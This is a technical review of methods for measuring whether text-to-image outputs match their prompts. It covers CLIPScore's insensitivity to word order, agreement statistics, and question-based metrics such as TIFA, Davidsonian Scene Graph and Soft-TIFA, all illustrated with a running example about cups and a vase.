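# Measuring whether text-to-image outputs match their prompts

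## What it means for an image to match its prompt

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most current models have two main parts. A text encoder converts the words into lists of numbers, or vectors, and a diffusion transformer uses those vectors to turn random noise into an image step by step. The same prompt gives a different picture when the starting noise is different. Commercial systems often expand the user's prompt first, a step known as prompt rewriting. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* that OpenAI's, Google's and Ideogram's image generators all do this.

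Text-to-image models often produce very good pictures that don't match their prompts. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest models produce photorealistic images and good lettering, and interpret long prompts far better than earlier models, but still struggle with spatial reasoning. A model asked for three cups may draw four, or may put the requested colours on the wrong objects. Researchers want to measure such mismatches automatically over thousands of images.

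### Faithfulness, and what it is not

The usual name for this match is faithfulness, though papers also use "alignment" or "adherence". *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines it as how precisely a generated image aligns with its prompt. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, a paper on testing faithfulness metrics, uses the phrase "semantic coherence" with the prompt. Neither wording specifies how to treat things the prompt rules out, so this report defines faithfulness as the degree to which an image shows what its prompt asks for and leaves out what the prompt excludes.

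Whether an image matches its prompt is separate from its quality (whether the objects are well formed), its realism and its aesthetic appeal. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked human raters separate questions about alignment and quality, and used examples in the instructions to teach them the difference. A picture of two dogs, one of which has two faces, matches the prompt "two dogs" but is of poor quality. A well-drawn toothbrush hovering above a bus passes on both questions if the prompt was for a toothbrush above a bus, even though this never happens in real life.

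Popularity is also a poor guide to whether images match their prompts. Ban and colleagues scored eleven commercial systems against detailed checklists of what each prompt required, then compared the results with a public leaderboard where users vote for the images they prefer. Among the eleven, recraft-v4 ranked tenth by votes but fourth by checklist, while hunyuan-image-3.0 ranked fifth by votes but tenth by checklist. They attribute the differences to voters sometimes preferring beauty to accuracy. That is plausible, but some of the gap may come from the prompts, because the checklists cover 310 deliberately hard ones and the votes cover everything users type.

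The best-known measure of image quality, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), does not measure faithfulness to the prompt either. *An overview of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that FID compares the means and covariances of features that the same pretrained network extracts from a set of generated images and a set of real ones. The calculation does not use the prompts, and *Text-Free Learning of a Natural Language Interface for Pretrained Face Generators* (2022) found that methods that ignore the text can get a good FID.

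### A running example

The prompt "two blue cups to the left of a red vase, with no spoon" contains seven requirements that a viewer can check one at a time: *cups*, *two*, *blue*, *vase*, *red*, *left of* and *no spoon*. Kamath and colleagues call such requirements atoms. Their own prompts contain no exclusions, so calling *no spoon* an atom stretches the term a little.

| Image | What it shows | Atoms it fails | Atoms met |
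|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two blue cups to the left of a red vase | None | 7 of 7 |
| B | Two red cups to the left of a blue vase | *blue*, *red* | 5 of 7 |
| C | Three blue cups to the left of a red vase | *two* | 6 of 7 |
| D | The same as A, plus a spoon | *no spoon* | 6 of 7 |

B fails on attribute binding, C on counting, and D on negation. Attribute binding means giving each property to the object the prompt assigns it to. An image with the cups on the right would fail on spatial relations.

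These results can be scored in two ways. Atom-level accuracy is the share of individual requirements met, here 24 of 28, or 86%. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of images that meet every requirement, here one in four, or 25%. Real models show the same gap. In a study by Kamath and colleagues, human raters judged that images from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image met 84.4% of the individual requirements, but only 31.0% of the images met all of theirs.

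Much of the gap between accuracy per atom and accuracy per image is arithmetic. If each atom comes out right 84.4% of the time, independently of the others, an image has about a 30% chance of getting seven right. The same calculation predicts that 60% of images will pass for prompts with three atoms, close to the 58% that people passed. For prompts with ten atoms it predicts 18%, but people passed only 4%, so something else also goes wrong in long prompts. To interpret an accuracy figure for an image model, readers first need to know whether it is per atom or per image.

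### Hard cases

The definition is easy to apply to images A to D. Other images and prompts strain it.

A prompt leaves most of the picture unstated. The example doesn't specify what the cups stand on, where the light comes from, or whether the result is a photograph or a woodcut. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) catalogue these gaps in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*. Some are defaults that people don't bother to write down, such as people wearing clothes. Some are objects that the scene implies, such as the tool a monkey would need to cut a cake. Others come from ambiguous wording, as in "a book on a chair and a toy beside it", where the toy could be beside the book or the chair. The natural rule is to count any choice consistent with the prompt as faithful, and to accept either reading of an ambiguous prompt. This rule is harder to apply to implied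 objects, because people will differ over what a scene implies. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) forbids checklist questions about anything the prompt does not mention or imply.

A prompt can also mention something that doesn't belong in the image. "The coach is as fierce as a tiger" calls for a coach, but Huang and colleagues show a generator putting a tiger on the team's emblem and banner. Across eight systems, 32% to 62% of the images for such figurative prompts showed the object of the comparison in an unrequested form, and 7% to 28% no longer made sense as a result. Both ranges probably overstate the everyday rate, since the researchers kept only prompts on which a generator had already failed at least once. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) makes a related point with the example of an island shaped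 like a dragon, where a checklist that looks for a dragon will reward the wrong picture.

*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) explains that a ball "to the right of the car" may be on the viewer's right or on the car's own right. This ambiguity arises only when the reference object has a front. *FoREST* (2025) separates reference objects with directions of their own, such as a cow or a car, from those without, such as a box or a pen. A vase has no front either, so "left" in the running example can only mean the viewer's left. Kamath and colleagues told their raters to use the viewer's left for everything, and to count an object behind and to the left as being on the left. The viewer's perspective works until a prompt specifies a different one. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man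 facing the viewer with chopsticks in his left hand, where the chopsticks should appear on the right side of the image.

*GenEval 2* had raters count a partly hidden object if a viewer could identify it clearly and unambiguously. A cup behind a vase would count, for example, if its rim and handle were visible. But if the prompt describes an object behind a barrier or on a surface turned away from the camera, a faithful image may not show the object at all.

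Additions make an image unfaithful if they contradict the prompt, as a third cup contradicts *two* and a spoon contradicts *no spoon*. Gu and colleagues apply the same logic to single objects, and mark an image wrong if it contains a second instance of something requested exactly once. Under the definition above, a tablecloth wouldn't affect faithfulness, and a horse standing behind the table wouldn't either, though that is harder to accept. Some researchers are stricter. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026), a benchmark for scientific illustrations, sorts content into required, optional and unsupported atoms and lowers an image's precision score for the unsupported ones. That suits diagrams, where an invented label can mislead. For everyday scenes, it would require a list of acceptable extras for every prompt, which most benchmarks don't have.

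Finally, some prompts describe little or nothing that can be drawn. Kamath and colleagues cite one, from an older benchmark, about the flavours of an aged wine and their effect on the palate. A picture of a wine glass may be a sensible response, but no viewer can check the taste. Milder cases are common. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that raters had trouble with "a futuristic sculpture", which is a matter of opinion, and with a bottle of Irn-Bru, which raters need to know is a Scottish soft drink. Keeping only the prompts on which raters agreed reasonably well left 531 of roughly 1,000 in one set and 725 of roughly 1,000 in another. For the excluded prompts, low agreement between a metric and people may be due more to the prompt than to the metric.

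### Why automate the judgement

Researchers still check other measures against human ratings, even though the design of the rating form changes the results. Human rating is also slow and expensive. Kamath and colleagues audited an older benchmark using 553 prompts and eight image models, six of which they ran again on rewritten prompts. With three raters per image, this came to 23,226 annotations, and each additional model would need at least 1,659 more. Huang and colleagues had tens of thousands of images and called labelling them all by hand infeasible. Training requires even more scoring. Ban and colleagues used their checklist score as a training signal, which meant scoring several new images per prompt at each of a thousand steps.

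Most recent metrics use a vision-language model (VLM) as the judge. A VLM takes an image and text as input and answers in text. It converts the image into vectors that a language model can process alongside the words. It then produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability at each step to every token in its vocabulary. Given image C and the question "Are there exactly two cups?", a VLM might assign a probability of 0.9 to "no" and 0.08 to "yes". A metric can take the more likely answer, or it can use the 0.08 as a graded score. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses the graded score, and adds together the probabilities of variants such as "yes" and "Yes".

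The best VLM judge that Ban and colleagues tried matched a human annotator's answers on 93.0% of 1,810 yes/no questions about 100 images. If its errors were independent, it would make at least one mistake on about 40% of images with seven atoms.

### Statistics of agreement

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same images. Suppose people rate the four images from 1 to 5 and give A a 5, C a 4, D a 3 and B a 2. A metric gives A 0.9, C 0.3, D 0.2 and B 0.1, so it ranks the images in the same order as people do.

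**Pearson correlation** measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1. Here it is 0.90 rather than 1 because the metric's scores for A and C are very far apart, while people's scores for them are close.

**Spearman correlation** applies the same formula to ranks instead of raw scores. The metric ranks the images exactly as people do, so the Spearman correlation is 1.

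**Kendall's tau** looks at pairs of images. It takes the number of pairs that the metric and the people put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total. All six pairs agree, so tau is also 1. (Human ratings often tie, and versions of tau differ in how they handle ties.)

If the metric swaps its scores for C and D, Pearson drops to 0.83, Spearman to 0.80 and tau to 0.67. These values all reflect the same single mistake, so a tau from one paper is not comparable with a Spearman from another. The choice of coefficient can matter a great deal on real data. Ramos and colleagues list a Pearson correlation of 0.302 and a Spearman correlation of 0.057 for CLIPScore, an early metric, on the human-rated collection RichHF-18K.

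Correlation is also unaffected by a constant shift in scores. When Ban and colleagues had a different language model write their checklists, the ranking of the eleven systems was stable and the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.991 (Pearson), yet every system scored 0.05 to 0.09 lower.

**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is used when people only pass or fail each image. It is the probability that a randomly chosen passing image scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting half. If a second correct image, E, with a metric score of 0.25 is added to the original example, there are six pairs of a correct image with a faulty one. The correct image scores higher in every pair except E against C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Even a high AUROC does not show where to set the pass mark.

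**Cohen's kappa** measures how well two sets of verdicts agree, such as a person's and a VLM's, after correcting for agreement by chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If each judge passes five of ten images and they agree on eight, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6. If each passes nine of the ten but they fail different images, they still agree on eight, but chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is −0.11. The correction matters more as image models improve, because a judge that passes nearly everything will then agree with people most of the time, even if it ignores the images.

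Huang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.70 between their VLM judge and human annotators, and 0.68 between the annotators themselves. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is for a two-way verdict and the second is for a choice among five labels, which is harder to agree on. They therefore don't show that the VLM is as reliable as a person.

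## Similarity scores: CLIPScore and its insensitivity to word order

A similarity score turns the image and the text into one vector each, then measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. CLIPScore is the longest-standing metric of this kind. Chen, Ross and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Modal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* that the developers of many influential image and video generators still use it to measure faithfulness, despite its well-known weaknesses. Those weaknesses come mostly from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), the OpenAI model that produces the vectors.

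### How CLIP learns to match images and captions

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each outputs a single vector. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, taking up to 20,000 pairs for each.

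CLIP's training is contrastive, which means that it learns to separate true image-caption pairs from false ones. Each training step takes a batch of N true pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, which gives N² values. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each image, a softmax function converts its N cosines into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the true caption's probability. The same calculation is done for each caption over the N images, and the two losses are averaged. Training therefore raises the cosines of the N true pairs and lowers those of the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so each step compares about a billion pairs.

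Before the softmax, CLIP multiplies the cosines by a learned factor capped at 100. At the cap, a caption whose cosine is 0.05 higher than another's gets e⁵, or about 148, times the other's probability. Since the true caption needs only a small lead, the objective does little to push its cosine towards 1.

Radford and colleagues chose this objective because it was efficient. Their first model predicted the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognise object categories three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted a "bag of words", the caption's words without their order. Switching the simpler model from predicting words to matching images with captions made it another four times more efficient.

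### From captions to prompts

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, wanted to grade captions that software had written for photographs. Most earlier metrics compared each caption with several human-written ones, which are expensive to collect. CLIPScore needs only the photograph and the caption. If **v** is the image vector and **c** is the vector for the caption, preceded by the words "A photo depicts", the formula is:

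CLIPScore(**c**, **v**) = 2.5 × max(cos(**c**, **v**), 0)

The factor of 2.5 and the zero floor make little practical difference. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine, and the values generally ranged from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 stretches the scores to a more readable range of roughly 0 to 1. They added the floor because a variant of the metric takes a harmonic mean, which negative values would break. The score's theoretical maximum is 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) notes.

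A cosine of 0.30 gives a CLIPScore of 0.75, but this does not mean that the image meets 75% of the prompt's requirements. The scaling suits only one version of CLIP, ViT-B/32. Other versions can produce a different range of cosines, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

CLIPScore followed human ratings more closely than earlier metrics did on literal descriptions of photographs, and it was also good at detecting wrong objects. Hessel and colleagues compared true captions with copies in which one noun phrase was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", and CLIPScore scored the true caption higher 87.2% of the time. It did worse on news photographs, where it agreed with people's choice between two machine-written captions only 65% of the time, compared with 93% for the best older metric. This was often because the image alone did not show which caption was right.

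The CLIPScore formula can be applied unchanged to generated images, with the prompt in place of the caption and the generated image in place of the photograph. However, evaluating captioning software involves comparing texts for a fixed image, while evaluating image models involves comparing images for a fixed prompt. A metric that ranks captions well may therefore not rank images well.

### Scoring the running example

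A crude model of CLIP shows how its score can go wrong. Suppose the prompt vector and the image vector are checklists of concepts, with a 1 for each concept present and a 0 for each one absent. The prompt "two blue cups to the left of a red vase, with no spoon" then contains seven concepts: *two*, *blue*, *cup*, *left of*, *red*, *vase* and *spoon*. The word "no" has no effect. The cosine is the number of shared concepts divided by the square root of (concepts in the prompt × concepts in the image).

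| Image | What it shows | Shared concepts | Concepts in image | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two blue cups to the left of a red vase | 6 | 6 | 0.93 |
| B | Two red cups to the left of a blue vase | 6 | 6 | 0.93 |
| C | Three blue cups to the left of a red vase | 5 | 6 | 0.77 |
| D | The same as A, plus a spoon | 7 | 7 | 1.00 |

A and B tie because both contain something red and something blue, and the checklist does not record which object is which color. D scores highest because the checklist includes the spoon, which the prompt names only to forbid, and D is the only image that shows one. Counting "no" as an eighth concept, which no image can show, lowers every score but leaves the order unchanged.

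Real CLIP vectors are richer than this crude model, and real cosines are much lower. The gap between A and C may also be smaller, since Chen and colleagues list object counts, along with spatial relations and attribute binding, among the things CLIP captures poorly. Still, experiments suggest that the model is roughly right for swapped colours. CLIP also handles negated captions badly.

### Tests with the same words in a different order

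Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, built a test of 400 items, each with two images and two captions. The captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Four experts wrote the captions and chose the images from a stock library. A model scores all four combinations of image and caption, which gives three results:

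- The **text score** is the share of items where each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other one.
- The **image score** is the share where each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other one.
- The **group score** is the share where both conditions hold.

Random scores would pass the text test 25% of the time, and the image test equally often, because each test requires two comparisons to both be correct. The group test requires both correct combinations to score higher than both incorrect ones, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orderings of four scores, or 16.67% of the time.

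| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50% | 88.50% | 85.50% |
| Random scores | 25.00% | 25.00% | 16.67% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.75% | 10.50% | 8.00% |

The image score is the closest to what CLIPScore does with generated images, since it holds the text fixed and compares images. CLIP scored well below chance on it, as one would expect from a model that mostly ignores word order. If the two captions have almost the same vector, the image closer to that vector scores higher for both captions, and the item fails. When the two images came from the same photo series, CLIP's image score was zero.

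On one group of 26 items, CLIP had a text score of 80.77%, compared with 76.92% for people. The group includes pairs like "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", where the words change form as well as position. A model could distinguish such captions by their words alone, without using word order.

Winoground tests more than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found that 19.5% of the items require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text, which leaves at least 68% with neither problem. Ramos and colleagues report far higher scores for recent metrics that use VLMs, so the items aren't impossible for software.

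Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) ran a larger and more focused test in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. They drew more than 50,000 cases from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, attributes and relations. Each case has one photograph and two captions, so guessing gives 50%. In the attribute cases, the wrong caption swaps two adjectives, such as "crouched" and "open" in a caption describing a crouched cat and an open door. CLIP chose the right caption in 62% of these cases, and in 49% of the 7,741 cases testing "to the left of". Compared with the 87.2% for wrong nouns, these results suggest that CLIP is much better at detecting which things are present than at matching attributes to them or telling how they are arranged, though the photographs and captions differ between the tests.

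"Bag of words" is an exaggeration, because CLIP is somewhat sensitive to word order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested it on photographs with one correct caption and four scrambled versions of that caption. CLIP scored the correct caption highest 46% of the time on COCO photographs and 59% of the time on Flickr30k photographs. A model that ignored word order would do no better than the 20% expected from guessing, because all five captions contain the same words.

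Their search experiment also had mixed results. With intact captions, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of the COCO photographs. When the researchers shuffled all the words in every caption, the figure fell to 34.1%. They describe the losses across models as marginal, which seems to understate CLIP's. But when they shuffled only nouns and adjectives, which can move "blue" from the cups to the vase, the figure was still 42.0%.

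*An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (2023) tested CLIPScore on captions with very similar wording but very different meanings. CLIPScore had difficulty with them, even though its scores correlate highly with human judgements of captions.

### Why CLIP can ignore word order

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the problem to the training task. If image A and its caption are in a batch with thousands of unrelated pairs, CLIP only has to detect cups, a vase, red and blue to pick out the right caption. Word order would matter if the batch also contained "two red cups to the left of a blue vase", but web data seldom provides such similar captions.

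NegCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on captions with swapped words and on pairs of similar images. The fine-tuning raised accuracy from 62% to 71% on attributes and from 63% to 81% on relations. Accuracy on "wearing" rose from 47% to 99%, but accuracy on "to the left of" rose only from 49% to 50%. This may be because NegCLIP learned which captions are plausible. A model can reject "the hat is wearing the person" without using the image, but a cup can just as easily be to the left of a vase as to the right.

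The same weakness may affect the image models being tested. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that generators with CLIP as their text encoder handle relations poorly because CLIP doesn't encode word order well. If so, CLIPScore would be least able to detect the mistakes those generators are most likely to make.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) examines whether CLIP's encoders lose the information about which colour belongs to which object, or whether the comparison of their outputs fails to use it. The experiments mainly used computer-generated scenes of two objects. When CLIP had to choose between a correct caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right 50% to 56% of the time across three datasets, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

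They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a single fact from a vector. One probe might predict the colour of the cube from the image vector. On CLEVR, a dataset of coloured shapes, the probes were right 96% of the time for image vectors and 100% for text vectors, compared with 12% for guessing. The test scenes used combinations of colour and object that did not appear in the probes' training data.

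Probe results need a baseline, however. The researchers also trained encoders to detect colours without linking them to objects, and probes still reached 66% accuracy on those encoders' image vectors and 85% on their text vectors. The evidence is therefore stronger for images than for text. It is also stronger for simple scenes, because accuracy on image vectors fell to around 60% when there were many objects.

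Even if both vectors contain the information, the cosine reflects it only when both encoders record it along the same direction. If the image encoder stores "the cup is blue" along one direction and the text encoder stores it along another, the match adds almost nothing to the score. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore multiplied the text vectors by a single matrix, which they trained with colour-swapped captions while leaving both encoders unchanged. Accuracy on CLEVR rose from 58% to 95%.

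The gain on real photographs was much smaller. Accuracy on the attribute test by Yuksekgonul and colleagues rose from 63% to 69%, close to the 71% that NegCLIP reached by updating the entire model. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying single objects, and the study did not cover negation. The problem seems to lie in matching text with images for colours in simple scenes, but the evidence that this is the whole problem in ordinary pictures is weaker.

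### The 77-token limit

CLIP's text encoder also has a maximum length, which Radford and colleagues give as 76 tokens and later papers usually give as 77. Text beyond the limit is normally cut off before scoring, so whether the image follows it doesn't affect the score. The running example fits easily, but a detailed paragraph may not. Prompts are more likely to exceed the limit if researchers score images against a rewritten, expanded prompt instead of the user's original one.

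Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, compared automatic scores with rankings from human votes when choosing models to caption a dataset of 103.8 million images. On long captions, standard CLIP scores agreed poorly with the human rankings because CLIP's text length limit dropped most of the detail. Scores from LongCLIP and Jina-CLIP-v2, which accept longer text, agreed better. A longer limit lets the encoder process the whole prompt, but it does not by itself make the score more sensitive to word order.

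### What the score is still good for

CLIPScore remains useful for checking whether an image broadly matches the subject of its prompt. It should easily separate a picture of cups and a vase from a picture of a horse. Low scores are therefore a reasonable warning that a model is ignoring its prompts, but CLIPScore is a poor way to rank models that nearly always draw the right objects. Of all the metrics that Ramos and colleagues compared, it agrees least with human ratings of generated images.

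CLIP scores are better suited to filtering training data. Web images often come with text that has little to do with them, and Aubin and colleagues describe how early data pipelines removed such pairs by setting a minimum CLIP score. Many small errors are acceptable as long as the filter removes most of the unrelated text. Some later pipelines use models trained specifically for filtering.

CLIPScore also takes little compute. In 2021, Hessel and colleagues could score about 4,000 image-caption pairs per minute on one consumer graphics card. Because CLIP encodes images and text separately, researchers can store the image vectors and reuse them. Aubin and colleagues include CLIP vectors with their dataset, so comparing a new prompt with all 103.8 million images requires encoding only the prompt. A VLM judge that processes the image and the question together would have to process every image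 again.

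## Breaking the prompt into questions: TIFA, Davidsonian Scene Graph and Soft-TIFA

CLIPScore barely distinguishes two blue cups beside a red vase from two red cups beside a blue vase, but asking "Are the cups blue?" separates them. Question-based metrics turn a prompt into a list of such questions, have a judge model answer each one from the image, and combine the answers into a score. Unlike CLIPScore's single cosine similarity, the individual answers also show what went wrong.

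The approach comes from research on text summaries. Researchers tested a summary by having a language model write questions about it and a second model check whether the original document supported the same answers. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treated the prompt as a summary of the image.

### TIFA

TIFA (Text-to-Image Faithfulness evaluation with question Answering) first gives the prompt and 15 worked examples to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. GPT-3 lists the prompt's elements, such as nouns, verbs, adjectives and short phrases. It then assigns each element to one of 12 categories and writes two questions about it. One is a yes/no question whose answer is "yes". The other is a multiple-choice question whose answer is the element itself. For *blue* in the running example, the questions might be "Are the cups blue?" and "What colour are the cups?", the second with the options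 red, blue, green and white.

A text-only model called UnifiedQA then answers every question from the prompt alone. TIFA keeps a question only if UnifiedQA picks the expected option and also gives nearly the same answer when it has no options. If GPT-3 had generated the question "What are the cups made of?" with the answer "china", UnifiedQA would find no support for that answer in the prompt, and TIFA would probably discard the question. The filter can't add questions that GPT-3 failed to generate.

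Finally, a visual question-answering (VQA) model answers the remaining questions from the image. The score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones:

TIFA = (number of answers that match) / (number of questions)

If each atom has one yes/no question and the judge makes no errors, the score is the share of atoms that the image satisfies. Image B therefore gets 5/7 because its colours are swapped.

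Hu and colleagues also released a fixed set of 4,081 prompts with 25,829 questions, so that researchers can compare image models on the same material. About half of the prompts are captions of real photographs, and the rest come from three older prompt collections. The questions fall into these categories:

| Category | Questions | Category | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 7,854 | Colours | 1,743 |
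| Animals and people | 3,501 | Counting | 986 |
| Other attributes | 3,399 | Food | 911 |
| Activities | 2,851 | Materials | 209 |
| Spatial relations | 2,265 | Shapes | 69 |
| Locations | 1,840 | Other | 201 |

The paper describes these as counts of elements, but they add up exactly to the number of questions. Counting makes up less than 4% of the set, so an image model could miscount nearly everything and still get a good overall score. The scores for each category are more informative.

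One result suggests that TIFA measures the image models and not just the difficulty of the questions. Scores for generated images fell quickly once a prompt named more than five objects, animals, people or foods. Scores for real photographs stayed level, so the judge's handling of crowded scenes did not cause the drop.

### Faults in the question lists

When people checked 1,000 of the filtered question-answer pairs, they found only seven unreasonable. But a question can be reasonable on its own and still make the list worse. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, described four such faults:

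- Compound questions ask about more than one fact. If the answer to "Is there a blue motorcycle?" is "no", the motorcycle may be missing, or it may be the wrong colour.
- Duplicate questions, such as "Is there a motorcycle?" and "What type of vehicle is this?", count one requirement twice.
- Invented questions ask about something that is not in the prompt.
- Invalid questions assume something that is not in the image, as "Is the motorcycle blue?" does when there is no motorcycle. VQA models often answer them anyway. For one image, a judge answered "no" to "Is there a car?" and "yes" to "Is the car playing soccer?"

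To measure the first two faults, experts reviewed the questions for 30 of TIFA's prompts. They compared TIFA's questions with those from an older method, VQ²A, and from the researchers' own method, Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG).

| Method | Questions about a single fact | Questions that are not duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 78.5% | 65.4% |
| VQ²A | 3.9% | 89.5% |
| DSG | 96.5% | 97.5% |

Thirty prompts is a small sample, but GPT-3.5 ranked the methods in the same order when it repeated the duplicate check on 160 prompts. Some of TIFA's duplicates are deliberate, since Hu and colleagues asked about each element twice to make the score less sensitive to wording. GPT-3 writes one yes/no question and one multiple-choice question per element, but the final set has 17,226 yes/no questions and only 8,603 multiple-choice questions, so the filter must have removed one of the questions for many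 elements. Those elements count half as much as the ones that kept both.

The evidence on invented questions is weaker. Experts compared DSG's questions with hand-written lists of what each prompt required. They found that 92.2% of the questions matched a listed requirement and that every requirement had a question. Some mismatches were a matter of taste, such as whether a prompt about "bags of luggage and purses" on a table needs a separate question on whether the purses are on the table. Cho and colleagues give these figures only for DSG, so the figures don't show how often the earlier methods invented questions.

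### The dependency graph

DSG is based on an idea from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued in the 1960s that a sentence about an action makes several separate claims about one event. On this view, "Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom at midnight" means that there was an event, it was a buttering of the toast by Jones, it happened in the bathroom, and it happened at midnight. If the sentence is true, each of these claims is too. DSG splits prompts into claims in the same way, but its claims are about objects rather than events.

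A language model does this in three steps, with a separate set of worked examples for each. It first writes the claims as tuples, or short ordered lists. The tuple has one item for an object, as in (cup), or for a feature of the whole picture, such as bright lighting. It has two items for an attribute, as in (cup, blue), and three for a relation, as in (left of, cup, vase). The model then turns each tuple into a yes/no question. Finally, it lists the tuple's parents, the claims that must be true for the question to make sense.

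The running example might produce this list:

| Tuple | Question | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| (cup) | Are there cups? | None |
| (cup, two) | Are there two cups? | (cup) |
| (cup, blue) | Are the cups blue? | (cup) |
| (vase) | Is there a vase? | None |
| (vase, red) | Is the vase red? | (vase) |
| (left of, cup, vase) | Are the cups to the left of the vase? | (cup), (vase) |
| (no spoon) | Is the scene free of spoons? | None |

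In this graph, *cups* and *vase* are at the top. Arrows run from *cups* to *two* and *blue*, from *vase* to *red*, and from both *cups* and *vase* to *left of*. *No spoon* isn't connected to anything. It fits the scheme poorly because DSG assumes that the right answer to every question is "yes", so the question about the spoon has to be worded awkwardly.

The arrows matter when an object is missing. Suppose an image shows only a red vase. A judge may correctly answer "no" when asked whether there are cups and whether there are two of them, but still answer "yes" when asked whether the cups are blue and whether they are to the left of the vase. If every answer counts, the image scores 5/7, the same as image B, which has all the right objects in the wrong colours. DSG changes the answer to "no" for every question below a failed one, so the image also fails *blue* and *left of* and scores 3/7.

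Cho and colleagues tested this rule on images from three generators, using Google's PaLI model as the judge. With the rule, PaLI's answers matched people's 73.8% of the time, up from 65.2%. Part of the gain may come from the rating form, which applied a similar rule by asking people to mark questions about missing objects as invalid. The rule makes the list of faults more accurate, but it hardly changes how well the overall score follows people's ratings of whole images. The correlation was 0.570 without the rule and 0.571 with it.

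The graph may also matter less for newer image models. Contradictory answers were most common with weak generators that left objects out. In the study by Kamath and colleagues, raters found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Qwen-Image drew about 99% of the requested objects. The models' mistakes were mostly in counts, positions and actions.

### Soft-TIFA

TIFA and DSG treat each answer as either right or wrong. A "yes" with a probability of 0.51 counts the same as one with a probability of 0.99, and seven questions allow only eight different scores, so many images tie. Ramos and colleagues found that DSG gave a perfect score to between 31% and 41% of the images in three human-rated collections and therefore could not rank those images against each other.

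Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues introduced in December 2025, uses the judge's probabilities instead. They designed it for GenEval 2, a set of prompts built from templates. Because each prompt's structure is known in advance, matching question templates can produce exactly one question per atom without a language model.

For the prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", the questions include "How many bicycles are in the image?" and "Are the cows plastic?" The judge assigns a probability to each expected answer. For one image from the generator FLUX.1-dev, it gave a probability of 0.00000008 to "four" for the number of bicycles and 0.00000005 to "three" for the number of cows, but 0.99 to each of the other five expected answers.

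Soft-TIFA combines the probabilities p₁ to pₙ with one of two averages:

Arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose the judge gives six of seven atoms a probability of 0.95 and the seventh 0.05. The arithmetic mean is (6 × 0.95 + 0.05) / 7, or 0.82. The geometric mean is (0.95⁶ × 0.05)^(1/7), or 0.62. If another image gets 0.82 on all seven atoms, both of its means are 0.82. Only the geometric mean separates the image with one clear fault from the image with slight doubt about every atom.

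The geometric mean follows prompt-level correctness because it is a root of the product of the atom probabilities. If the judge's probabilities are accurate and independent, this product is the probability that the image meets every requirement. In the example it is only 0.037, because one small factor makes the product small, just as one failed atom makes the image fail. Taking the seventh root does not change how images rank on seven-atom prompts, but it makes scores easier to compare across prompts of different lengths. Without the root, an image with 0.95 on every atom would score 0.86 for a three-atom prompt and 0.60 for a ten-atom prompt.

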